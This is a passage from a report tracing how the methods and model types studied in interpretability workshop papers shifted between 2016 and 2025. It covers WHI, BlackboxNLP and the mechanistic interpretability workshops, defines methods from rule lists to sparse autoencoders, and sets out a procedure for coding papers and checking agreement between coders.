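# How the methods and models in interpretability workshop papers changed, 2016–2025

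## The workshops, the models and the methods

Interpretability research tries to explain what machine-learning models do and why. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so even the people who trained it often cannot say how it arrived at an answer. Between 2016 and 2025, researchers changed both the models they studied and the methods they used. Early papers dealt largely with rules, decision trees and image classifiers, while many later ones look inside language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Papers from workshops at the large conferences record this change year by year, often before it reaches the formally published literature.

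### What a workshop is

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which select papers strictly. In 2016 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted about one submission in four and printed every accepted article in its proceedings (ICML, 2016). A workshop is a smaller event, usually one day long, that its own organisers run alongside the main conference, with a separate call for papers and lighter reviewing. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, 2025) describes workshops at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, formerly NIPS) as informal venues for work in progress and asks organisers to discourage finished work. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) adds that all NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, meaning that they do not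 appear in proceedings, which usually leaves authors free to publish the same work elsewhere later. It also asks organisers to recruit enough reviewers for each paper to receive three reviews.

Workshop papers show current interests early, partly because their submission deadlines are late. Submissions to the ICML 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability closed on 29 May, for an event on 27 July. NeurIPS (2025) suggested a longer gap, with a workshop deadline of 22 August for events in early December, but this was still later than the main-conference deadline. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) opened on 5 August, and papers already under review for the main conference were welcome. The set of workshops also changes, because organisers must apply each year and the NeurIPS chairs judge whether the topic matters now, giving no credit for belonging to an existing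 series.

A workshop paper is still an imperfect record of what researchers were thinking at the time. The organisers of ICML's *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning* (2016) encouraged authors to bring work they had already published. The same paper can also appear at more than one workshop. Partnership on AI's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes a paper that two ICML workshops accepted in the same year. Some workshops also publish papers formally. Under BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025), authors can choose between archival and non-archival submission. Papers from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025), a workshop at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), appear in the conference proceedings.

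### The main workshops

Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney organised the first ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) in 2016. Their announcement, in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), addressed both people who build interpretable models and people who explain black-box models, whose reasoning a person cannot follow. The 2017 topics in ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* ranged from rule learning to deep neural networks, and the organisers had doctors, judges and business executives in mind as users. Wang, Wang and colleagues merged the fourth WHI with a workshop on interactive data analysis in *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019). The 2020 announcement by Weller, Xiang and colleagues, *5th ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, reused a central sentence of the 2016 announcement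 almost word for word. This reuse is a reason to rely on the papers for evidence of what researchers did, because a call for papers records only what the organisers hoped for, or perhaps just text they had on file.

Other workshops also covered interpretability from WHI's first year. NIPS (2016) listed a December workshop on interpretable machine learning for complex systems. A year later, NIPS hosted *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017), whose organisers complained that nobody had yet shown how useful the proposed methods were in practice.

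Language researchers got their own workshop in 2018, when BlackboxNLP began in Brussels at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) lists systematically altering inputs and trying to decode knowledge from a network's internal representations among the workshop's approaches.

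Workshops on "explainable AI", or XAI, which has much the same aim as interpretability, followed between 2020 and 2023. The organisers of ICML's *XXAI* counted heat maps for deep-network classifiers among the field's successes and asked for work that went beyond them. *XxAI* (Holzinger, 2022) collects revised papers from the event. In 2021 the organisers of an ICML workshop on the theory and criticism of XAI objected that the field had no theoretical definition of its subject and no settled way to check whether an explanation is correct. XAI in Action, at NeurIPS 2023, concentrated on applications in health, law and science. Its organisers required authors to state which method they used, and its *Call for Papers* gives LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and influence functions as examples. All four are attribution methods, which trace a prediction back to inputs or training data.

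Seven months later, the ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability opened in Vienna, with a call for papers that focused heavily on circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders. The two programmes differed largely because two communities held separate meetings, rather than because the field had changed in half a year. Counting different workshops can therefore shift the totals even when no single workshop has changed. BlackboxNLP offers the longest check against this problem because it met every year from 2018 to 2025.

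The second mechanistic workshop took place at NeurIPS on 7 December (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno present the ICML 2026 event as the third. Other workshops in 2025 crossed the old boundaries between research areas. ACL's call for the *1st Workshop on the Interplay of Model Behavior and Model Internals* (2025) opens with the complaint that researchers who study language models' behaviour and those who study their internals often work in isolation.

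| Workshop | Host conference | Dates, 2016–2025 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) | ICML | 23 June 2016; 2017; 2018; 14 June 2019 (within Human in the Loop Learning); 17 July 2020 | Readable models and explanations of black boxes |
| Visualization for Deep Learning | ICML | 23 June 2016; 2017 | Visual tools for understanding neural networks |
| Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems | NIPS | 9 December 2016 | Interpretable models for complex systems |
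| Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning | NIPS | 2017 | Theory and usefulness of existing techniques |
| BlackboxNLP | EMNLP in 2018 and 2025 | Yearly, from 1 November 2018 to 9 November 2025 | Neural networks that process language |
| XXAI | ICML | 18 July 2020 | Explanation beyond heat maps and deep classifiers |
| Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI | ICML | 2021 | Foundations and limits of explainable AI |
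| XAI in Action | NeurIPS | 16 December 2023 | Applications of explainable AI |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | ICML, then NeurIPS | 27 July 2024; 7 December 2025 | Internal workings of neural networks |
| Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future | NeurIPS | 2024 | Interpretable models, old and new |
| Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision | CVPR | June 2025 | Internal workings of image models |
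| Actionable Interpretability | ICML | 2025 | Practical uses of interpretability findings |
| Interplay of Model Behavior and Model Internals | COLM (Conference on Language Modeling) | 10 October 2025 | Links between behaviour and internals |

### The models

Suppose a woman who has always paid her debts applies for a bank loan. Her application contains a table of figures (income, debts, years in her job), a scanned payslip and one sentence she wrote, "I have never missed a payment." The bank turns her down because of a model's error. What an analyst can do about the error depends heavily on the kind of model the bank used.

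A rule list is an ordered series of if–then statements in which the first one whose condition is met determines the outcome: if debts exceed half of income, reject; otherwise, if the applicant has been in her job for less than two years, reject; otherwise, accept. A decision tree arranges similar questions as branches. Both suit tabular data (data in rows and columns). A tree ensemble combines the answers of many trees, often hundreds. An analyst can read any one tree but can hardly follow all of them combined, so the WHI organisers of 2017 counted large ensembles as black boxes, along with deep neural networks.

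A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the network's weights, the fixed numbers that govern this arithmetic. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. An image classifier, usually a neural network in these papers, assigns a label to a picture based on its pixels. The bank might use one to sort payslips into genuine and forged. A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, which must still reflect "never" when the network reaches "missed". A transformer language model predicts text using attention layers, which let it draw directly on other words in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process the result at each word. Either language network could wrongly label the applicant's sentence as an admission of bad debts.

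### The methods

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide interpretability research into threads according to the questions researchers are trying to answer. Some researchers build models that people can read. Others ask why a model made one particular decision, a question that became more important with large neural networks. Mechanistic researchers ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. The division works well enough as a guide to the methods. Sharkey and colleagues, who are mechanistic researchers themselves, claim only that it roughly follows the field's changing aims, and they note that work on readable models continues.

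An *interpretable-by-design model*, such as a short rule list, is built so that a person can read its reasoning directly. An analyst can go down the list, find that a rule requiring two years in a job rejected an applicant, and change that rule.

Several methods explain individual decisions by models whose inner workings people cannot interpret. A *behavioural test* changes the input in a planned way and records how the output changes. For example, if an analyst deletes "never" from an applicant's sentence and the label stays the same, the analyst may suspect that the model ignores the word.

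A *local surrogate* is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one near a single input; LIME is the standard example. The analyst generates many slight variations of the rejected application, records the model's output for each, and fits a short formula to those outputs. In this case, years in the job has the largest weight in the formula.

A *feature attribution* is a score for each input feature that says how much it contributed to one prediction, and SHAP and integrated gradients are two ways to compute such scores. For the rejected application, income might get a small score in favour and the short time in the job a large one against. (The weights in a local surrogate's formula can serve as scores of this kind too, so the two classes overlap.)

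A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels, and Grad-CAM is a common way to make one. If a classifier labels a payslip a forgery and the map highlights a coffee stain, the analyst can check whether the stain led to the label.

*Training-data attribution*, usually done with influence functions, scores the training examples instead of the input features. The analyst might use it to find a few old applications that a clerk had mislabelled.

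*Concept attribution* measures how much a human-named concept, such as "stained paper", affects a model's prediction. For a classifier that detects forged documents, the analyst gathers scans with and without stains and tests whether the concept makes the classifier more likely to predict "forged".

The remaining methods examine what happens inside the network. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. If a probe can detect from the activations that the applicant's sentence contains a negation, then the activations contained that information even though the model mislabelled the sentence.

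*Attention analysis* examines how much a network draws on each word while processing another. A weak link from "missed" to "never" would be a clue, but Sharkey and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention patterns can often mislead.

*Activation patching* replaces activations from one run of a model with those from another to see how they affect the output. For example, an analyst runs the model on "I have always paid on time", which it labels correctly. The analyst then copies activations from that run, one piece at a time, into a run where the model gives the wrong label, and notes which piece corrects the label.

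A *circuit* is a small set of connected model components that together produce a particular behaviour, and circuit analysis is the search for that set. In this example, the circuit might be a few components that respond to "missed a payment" and make rejection more likely, with no input from "never".

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The analyst checks which features were active on the applicant's sentence and finds one associated with unpaid debt but none associated with negation.

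*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal parts compute its behaviour, and also the name of a research community. This report does not count it as a separate method class because people define it differently. The organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop described it as reverse engineering, often through weights and activations, to find circuits. A year later, the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop asked for any paper that helps researchers use a network's internal states to understand it, which includes most work on probes. Researchers also present these methods outside workshops of that name. For example, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition at BlackboxNLP to locate circuits in language models.

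### What each method requires

Someone with query access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer of an online service does. Gradients measure how much an output would change if one number in the input or inside the network changed slightly. Activations and weights are the internal numbers described above. Someone who has the weights and the code to run them can compute the outputs, gradients and activations. This is why open weights, which anyone can download, run and inspect, matter so much to this research.

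| Method class | Least access to the model | What else the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable-by-design model | None to an existing model; the researcher trains a new one | Training data |
| Behavioural test | Queries | Planned variations of the input |
| Local surrogate | Queries | Many altered copies of one input |
| Feature attribution | Queries for versions that alter or remove features; gradients for integrated gradients | Often a neutral input for comparison |
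| Saliency map | Gradients for most versions, plus activations for Grad-CAM; queries if the researcher covers parts of the image in turn | The image |
| Training-data attribution | Weights and gradients | The training data |
| Concept attribution | Activations and gradients | Examples with and without the concept |
| Probe | Activations | Examples labelled for the property |
| Attention analysis | The attention values, a kind of activation | Text to run through the model |
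| Activation patching | Activations, with the power to overwrite them during a run | Pairs of inputs that differ in the right way |
| Circuit analysis | As for activation patching, and often weights | A narrowly defined behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations in very large numbers; power to overwrite them in order to test a feature | Computing power, or an SAE that someone else has trained and released |

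Some of the methods in the more demanding rows were already in use in the early years. Researchers at the first BlackboxNLP were decoding knowledge from internal representations, which requires access to activations. Anyone who trains their own network has full access to it from the start. It was harder to get access to the internals of a large language model that someone else had trained.

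## How to assemble the papers and classify them

To measure how methods and models changed, a researcher needs each workshop's list of accepted papers and a way of labelling them that a second person could repeat. No one seems to have published such a study. The closest is *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), which examines how much interpretability research influences the rest of natural language processing. It uses papers from the main ACL and EMNLP conferences instead of workshops, and counts 90 on interpretability and analysis in 2020 and 160 in 2023. Those totals show that the field grew, but not which methods grew. The counts in later sections therefore come from reading published lists, with no second coder to check them, so small differences between them mean little. A full study would need the procedure set out in this section.

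### Choosing the workshops

The researcher should set the rule for including workshops before reading any papers, because it is tempting to add a workshop later if its programme supports the report's argument. A workable rule is to include every workshop from 2016 to 2025 that ran alongside a major machine-learning or language-processing conference and whose call for papers was mainly about explaining or understanding models.

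Under this rule, a workshop can qualify whatever its name. The 2025 Interplay Workshop, on model behaviour and model internals, qualifies, although a search for "interpretability" in workshop titles would miss it. Missing it would matter, because the first entry in its *Accepted Papers* uses sparse autoencoders. The rule excludes NEMI (2025), a New England workshop on mechanistic interpretability with its own list of accepted work, because it met at a university in Boston rather than at a conference. This loses some relevant papers, but including them would mean finding regional meetings for all the other years too, and many of those probably left no list.

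### Finding the accepted papers

No single archive holds all the papers. The WHI organisers posted indexes on arXiv, a server where researchers deposit papers before or instead of formal publication. *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and Varshney, 2016) lists 24 papers, and *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Varshney and Weller, 2018) lists 17. BlackboxNLP's archival papers are in the ACL Anthology, the public archive of language-processing research. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) took all its submissions through OpenReview, a peer-review website, and accepted 93 papers. The main conferences' websites also have pages for some workshop papers.

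All of these sources can have gaps. NeurIPS's *Posters (Session 2)* (2025), an entry on the conference website for that year's mechanistic workshop, lists no papers. BlackboxNLP (2024) accepted 35 full papers and 18 non-archival abstracts from 91 submissions, so a researcher who downloads only the proceedings will miss a third of the programme. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* page for 2025 sorts its entries by submission type and lists 28 full papers, which makes an omission easier to spot.

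Where a workshop has an index, it is better to copy it than to search arXiv for the workshop's name, because the search misses papers. For the 2016 workshop, a search for the standard phrase would find 22 of the 24 papers in the index. Of the other two, one has a note that it was presented at a different ICML workshop, on machine learning for social good, and the other has a note with a different wording of the workshop's name. A search would also miss one paper in the 2018 index, about whether a stated accuracy affects people's trust in an algorithm, because it has no arXiv record.

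For each workshop and year, the researcher should record where and when they searched, how many papers the organisers announced and how many they found. If no list of papers survives for a year, the researcher should record that year's count as missing rather than zero, because zero would mean that the workshop had no papers.

### Removing duplicates

The poster list for the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) has 83 entries but only 82 papers, because submission 66 appears twice, once with "Metacognition" in the title and once with "Metacognitive". A script that compares exact titles would keep both.

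Titles can also change completely. At WHI 2018, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) presented a benchmark of attribution methods titled *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*. The workshop's index now lists it as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, with the comment "In NeurIPS 2019", whereas the comments on most entries name the workshop. Comparing authors and abstracts catches cases like this.

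*InversionView* by Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) won second prize at the ICML mechanistic workshop in July, and a version appeared in the NeurIPS main conference that year. An index of machine-learning papers lists the workshop version separately, with a slightly different abstract. The ICML organisers also accepted papers being presented at other workshops.

A reasonable rule is to count a paper once for each workshop that accepted it, since each acceptance is evidence about that workshop, but only once in the year's total. The main-conference version does not count. If the workshop version is still available, the coder should read that one, because authors often add experiments later.

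### Coding on two axes

A coder then labels each paper twice, once by method and once by the kind of model it explains. The method labels are the twelve classes introduced earlier, from interpretable-by-design models to sparse autoencoders, plus "other". The model labels are readable models (such as rules or trees), tree ensembles, image classifiers, recurrent networks, transformer language models, and anything else, such as image generators.

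A single label combining method and model would hide cases where researchers applied old methods to new models. *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction* applies feature attribution to GPT-2, a transformer language model, and Mamba, another kind of sequence model, both adapted to predict sepsis. Its method belongs with the early work and its models with the recent work. If many papers were like it, the model totals would change while the method totals stayed the same, and an explanation of the shift would only need to account for the new models.

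A paper can have several method labels, so the shares of the method classes can add up to more than 100%. To limit the number of labels, a coder labels only the methods that a paper proposes, tests or uses to reach a finding, not those included just for comparison. Where two classes overlap, the coder uses the narrower one, so a heat map over pixels is labelled as a saliency map and not also as a feature attribution. A paper that studies no particular model or method, such as the WHI 2016 paper on European Union regulations and a "right to explanation", gets "none" on both axes. It should still count in the total, because otherwise the percentages would describe only part of the programme.

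### Five coded examples

*Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, by Su, Wei and colleagues (2016), from the first WHI, takes little judgement to classify. The method is an interpretable-by-design model and the model type is a rule. A two-level rule joins simple conditions with AND to make clauses, then joins the clauses with OR, or the other way round. The algorithm looks for a rule that makes few errors and uses few features, with a single number setting the penalty for each extra feature. One of the rules it learned predicts Parkinson's disease if one measure of a person's voice is above a threshold, or if four others are all below theirs. For another paper at that workshop, which extracted rules from a tree ensemble, the model type would be the ensemble, because that is what the rules explain.

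Hooker and colleagues tested methods that other people had proposed. For every picture in a large collection, they ranked the pixels by the importance that a given method assigned to them, and replaced the top-ranked share with an average colour. They then trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch on the altered pictures. If the ranking was right, accuracy should fall sharply. Without retraining, accuracy might fall simply because the altered pictures differ from the intact ones the classifier was trained on. Several of the methods did no better than a random ranking. The paper is labelled "saliency map" and "image classifier". Since a label covers the methods a paper studies as well as those it uses, a rise in saliency papers could partly consist of papers criticising saliency maps. A yes-or-no note on whether a paper mainly evaluates existing methods would separate evaluations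 from papers that use the methods.

*InversionView* needs the most labels. To learn what information an activation carries, Huang and colleagues look for all the inputs that would produce nearly the same activation. If those inputs all have John as their subject and share nothing else, the activation encodes only that the subject is John. For an activation z, they define the set of inputs x for which D(f(x), z) ≤ ε, where f(x) is the activation that x produces, D is a distance measure and ε is a threshold the researcher picks. There are too many possible inputs to check, so they trained a second network, a decoder, to propose likely members of the set, and then measured the distance for each proposal.

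One of Huang and colleagues' test cases was a small transformer that counts how often a letter occurs in a string. The decoder's proposals showed that the count became much more distinct after a feed-forward layer. Huang and colleagues used attention patterns to trace where the count went next, and activation patching to confirm the route. They also read out the contents of a known circuit in GPT-2. The paper therefore gets the labels activation patching, circuit analysis and attention analysis, with "other" for the decoder. The decoder learns to read activations, as a probe does, but it is not classified as a probe because a researcher who trains a probe must choose in advance which property to look for, and Huang and colleagues designed their method to avoid that choice. The model type is a transformer language model.

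The other two examples both come from the Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML 2025 but have almost nothing in common. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) explains why a hospital model's estimate of a patient's risk has changed since the last measurement. It is a feature attribution method that adds the newest measurements in random orders, records how far each one moves the prediction, and averages the results. The scores approximate Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a total fairly among contributors. Here, the total is the change in risk. The method works with any model that accepts queries, but "any" is not a useful model type, so the coder records the model used in the tests, an LSTM, which is a common kind of recurrent network. The WHI programme of 2018 already had a paper on visualising LSTMs that read heart recordings.

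McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to flag conversations, such as those involving medical advice, in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences. The probes read activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weights model. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model monitor used for comparison caught 55%, though such monitors can take up to a million times more compute to run. The paper's labels are "probe" and "transformer language model". The comparison monitors get no label, and neither does GPT-4o, which the authors used to write and annotate their data.

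This paper aims to monitor a model more than to explain it, but the classification scheme doesn't record that difference. The same label applies to a linguist's 2018 paper on whether a network represents grammar and a safety researcher's 2025 paper on detecting problems with little compute.

### How much of each paper to read

| Paper | Method labels | Model type | Where the coder finds them |
|---|---|---|---|
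| Su and colleagues, WHI 2016 | Interpretable-by-design model | Rule | Both in the title |
| Hooker and colleagues, WHI 2018 | Saliency map | Image classifier | Both in the full text; the abstract mentions only input features and deep neural networks |
| Huang and colleagues, ICML 2024 | Activation patching, circuit analysis, attention analysis, other | Transformer language model | Circuits, decoder and model in the abstract; patching and attention in the full text |
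| Kim, Mun and colleagues, ICML 2025 | Feature attribution | Recurrent network | Method in the title; model in the full text |
| McKenzie and colleagues, ICML 2025 | Probe | Transformer language model | Method in the title; model in the abstract |

The title is enough to identify the method for three of the five papers. Abstracts provide more information, but two of them don't specify the model type. A practical compromise is to read every abstract and open the full text only when the method or model type is still unclear. However, the abstract of *InversionView* gives both, so a coder would not open the paper and would miss two of its labels. Reading the full text of a random sample of papers would show how often this happens. Coders must read papers from every year to the same depth, because a coder who reads recent papers more closely will find more methods in them.

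Software could help sort the papers. Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a paper's conference track from its title and abstract. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed papers and false hits, was 0.61 out of 1. When it only had to separate interpretability papers from the rest, it was right for 78% of one test set and 88% of another. That might be accurate enough to find candidate papers, but distinguishing papers that use patching from those that use probing is probably harder.

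### Whether two coders agree

Two careful people could disagree about whether the attention patterns in *InversionView* count as a method or as background. To find out how often this happens, both should classify the same papers independently and then compare their answers label by label.

The raw percentage of agreement is misleading because two coders who almost never use a label will agree on most papers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of papers the coders agree on and c is the share they would agree on by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. All the numbers in this table are invented.

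| 100 papers (invented numbers) | Probe | Concept attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders give the label | 24 | 2 |
| Only the first coder gives it | 6 | 4 |
| Only the second coder gives it | 6 | 4 |
| Neither gives it | 64 | 90 |
| Agreement, p | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement, c | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.29 |

For "probe", each coder gives the label to 30 papers in 100. By chance, they would both say yes for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the papers and both say no for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so they would agree on 0.58. They actually agree on 0.88, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.71. For "concept attribution", the coders agree on more papers, but kappa is only 0.29 because nearly all of that agreement is on papers where neither of them used the label. Both used it on just two papers. Because kappa is so low, the coders should rewrite the definition and start again before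 anyone uses the label to identify a trend.

Mosbach and colleagues reported raw agreement above 90% for their own coding. That is reassuring for common themes but gives little information about agreement on rare ones.

### What can distort the counts

Counting each year's database results for "mechanistic interpretability" would be much quicker, but it would include too many unrelated papers, because "mechanistic" is an ordinary word in biology, physics and engineering. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched three databases for the phrase for their survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (November 2025). In PubMed, which covers medicine, most of the results were about mechanistic explanations in medicine. One study, for example, combined machine learning with mechanistic models of glioblastoma, a brain tumour.

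It also misses a lot. In April 2025 it returned only 24 results in Web of Science, a general index, though they were accurate. The survey attributes this to researchers who do this work without using the name, and to the many findings that appeared only on blogs and forums. Its figures are not quite consistent, since elsewhere it gives 23 Web of Science results for 2024 alone and 9 for 2023. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka eventually added "machine learning" to the search and plotted results only from Scopus, the third database.

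Workshop lists show roughly how much such searches miss. The ICML mechanistic workshop alone accepted about four times as many papers in 2024 as Web of Science returned for the whole year. Six papers at Actionable Interpretability have "sparse autoencoder" in their titles, but none of those titles contains "mechanistic interpretability". Even at WHI 2016, whose name included "interpretability", only 11 of the 24 titles include that word or "interpretable". Searching abstracts as well would work better, but measuring the improvement would require the full list.

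What researchers call a method also changes over time. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability and that researchers now often class it as mechanistic. A coder who relied on the authors' own descriptions could record a surge in mechanistic work when only the name had changed. This is more likely because people use "mechanistic" in four different senses. It is safer to code what the authors did. A small classifier trained on activations is a probe in both 2018 and 2025, whatever its authors call it. The drawback is that new techniques end up under "other". If that class grows, the coder has to add a new one and recheck the papers from earlier years.

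The largest error probably comes from a change in which workshops are counted. Reviewers for the 2024 mechanistic workshop judged submissions partly on relevance to its topics, so its programme was almost certain to have a high share of papers on circuits and sparse autoencoders. Suppose an older workshop accepts 50 papers a year, and 20 of them, or 40%, study the internals of models. If the researcher adds a new workshop with 93 papers that all study internals, the combined share rises to 113 out of 143, or 79%, although the older workshop has not changed. The researcher can avoid this mistake by reporting each workshop separately and giving more weight to BlackboxNLP's unbroken series.

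Still, the 93 papers at the new workshop are evidence of a real change in the field. A post on the Alignment Forum, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024), called the event "a lagging indicator" of the field's growing academic legitimacy. If this is right, the work had been building up for some time before the workshop existed, and since much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums, the lists will date the change too late and make it look more sudden than it was.

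## Rules, trees and local explanations at the ICML workshops of 2016–2018

The WHI organisers accepted 24 papers in 2016, 9 in 2017 and 17 in 2018. Judging by their titles, most of the 2016 papers are about rules, trees, recommender systems or tools for text, or argue a position on what interpretability is for. *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) lists so few papers that each makes up 11% of the programme, so it is safer to read the three years together than to look for a trend among them.

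The table sorts the WHI papers by title, so many remain unclassified. It also includes the December 2016 NIPS workshop on interpretable machine learning, whose papers can be sorted more finely using their abstracts. Nuit Blanche's *#NIPS2016* (2016), a post on a research blog, reprints 31 of those abstracts.

| Workshop | Papers | Method classes | Model types |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHI 2016 | 24 | Mostly rule and tree methods, tools for text and recommendation, and position papers; saliency maps almost absent | Mostly rules, trees, tree ensembles, recommenders and text models |
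| WHI 2017 | 9 | Interpretable-by-design model 1; feature attribution 1; other, none or unclear 7 | Readable model 1; tree ensemble 1; other, none or unclear 7 |
| WHI 2018 | 17 | Interpretable-by-design model 2; local surrogate 2; saliency map 2; other, none or unclear 11 | Image model 4; readable model 2; recurrent network 1; other, none or unclear 10 |
| NIPS 2016 | 31 | Interpretable-by-design model 11; feature attribution 5; local surrogate 3; saliency map 1; probe 1; other or none 10 | Readable model 7; tree ensemble 2; image model 2; recurrent network 2; other, any or none 18 |

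The mix of papers at the NIPS workshop is much like WHI's. About a third of the abstracts present models that people can read, including a decision list for treating asthma patients. Been Kim helped organise both workshops, which may partly explain the similarity. One NIPS paper trained classifiers to detect properties such as length and hashtags from numerical representations of tweets. This method, known as probing, therefore appeared at a workshop almost two years before BlackboxNLP began.

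None of these programmes seems to include a transformer. In 2016 none could have, because Google researchers published the design only in June 2017.

### Whether the field began with saliency maps

The workshop programmes give little support to the common account that interpretability research started with saliency maps on image classifiers. Saliency maps are clearly the subject of two papers at WHI 2018 and none at WHI 2017. At NIPS 2016, Grad-CAM is the only clear case. Two other papers there concern ways of dividing a network's output among its inputs, whose results researchers often draw as heat maps, so at most 3 of the 31 papers are about saliency maps.

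Readable models are much older than saliency maps. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces the field back to regression, more than 200 years ago, and to rule-based machine learning in the 1960s. The idea of imitating a complex model with a simple one also came before saliency maps. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1996 method for extracting a decision tree from a neural network and a 2013 reference for saliency maps.

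Still, research on images was more common than the WHI papers suggest. In 2016, ICML held its workshop on visualization for deep learning on the same day as WHI, so researchers with a new kind of heat map had good reason to go there instead. In 2017, NIPS hosted both a workshop on explaining and visualizing deep learning and a broader symposium. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017) lists 25 papers from the symposium. Eight of the titles refer to deep learning or neural networks, and seven of the papers are listed under computer vision on arXiv. No WHI paper from that year meets either criterion. The two lines of work developed in parallel, and a history that begins with saliency maps probably takes the deep-learning workshops as its starting point.

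### Learning a short rule

The most direct way to get a readable model is to search for one. Wei and colleagues, whose rule for Parkinson's disease appeared among the coding examples, give every candidate rule a cost and look for the cheapest:

cost = changes needed to correct the rule's mistakes + θ × number of conditions in the rule

The number θ is the penalty for each condition in a rule. Suppose a bank's rule is to accept an applicant who has (a high income OR a home) AND (two years in the job OR no debts). One applicant whom the bank should accept has only a high income. She fails the second clause, and the bank could accept her by adding one condition that she meets to that clause, so she adds 1 to the total penalty. Another applicant, whom the bank should refuse, meets all four conditions. To refuse him, the bank would have to remove both conditions from one clause, so he adds 2.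 With θ at 0.1, the four conditions add 0.4, and the total is 3.4. An ordinary count of errors would treat the two mistakes as equal, although the first is easier to fix.

Finding the optimal rule is NP-hard even with a single clause, so no known method solves every instance of the problem quickly. Wei and colleagues therefore improve one clause at a time, holding the others fixed. They set aside the cases that the fixed clauses already reject correctly and relearn the chosen clause from the rest. Their second algorithm matches each case that the rule should reject with the clause closest to rejecting it, then relearns all the clauses separately.

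They tested both algorithms on ten public data sets, with at most five clauses per rule. The table compares the first algorithm with C5.0, a decision-tree program that can also produce rules, and RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995. Each cell gives the error rate on new data and the average number of conditions.

| Data set | One clause at a time | C5.0 | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma telescope | 17.4%, 11 conditions | 14.1%, 367 | 15.1%, 110 |
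| Musk | 7.5%, 27 | 3.1%, 155 | 3.7%, 92 |
| Parkinson's disease | 12.8%, 8 | 16.4%, 17 | 10.7%, 6 |
| TRANS | 23.8%, 0 | 21.7%, 7 | 21.5%, 5 |

On the telescope data, the new algorithm was about three percentage points less accurate, but it produced a rule that a person could read in a minute. On the Parkinson's data, RIPPER's rule was both shorter and more accurate. C5.0 and RIPPER ranked slightly ahead of the two new algorithms on error across all ten data sets, so the main argument for the new algorithms is that they produce shorter rules for large data sets.

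The last row shows a weakness in using length to measure interpretability. On two of the ten data sets, both algorithms returned rules with no conditions. Such rules are as short as possible, but they give everyone the same answer, so a doctor would learn nothing from them about an individual patient.

### Simplifying a tree ensemble

Tree ensembles posed a harder problem because they are often far more accurate than any model a person can read. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports, for example, that when predicting household income from survey answers, a single tree explained 28% of the variation in new data and an ensemble of 500 trees explained 55%.

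Hara and Hayashi (2016), in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, proposed keeping the ensemble for predictions and fitting a second, much simpler model to explain it. Each tree cuts the space of possible inputs into boxes. Laid on top of one another, the trees' boxes form hundreds or thousands of small regions, each with its own prediction. Hara and Hayashi replace them with a number of regions that the user picks, in these steps:

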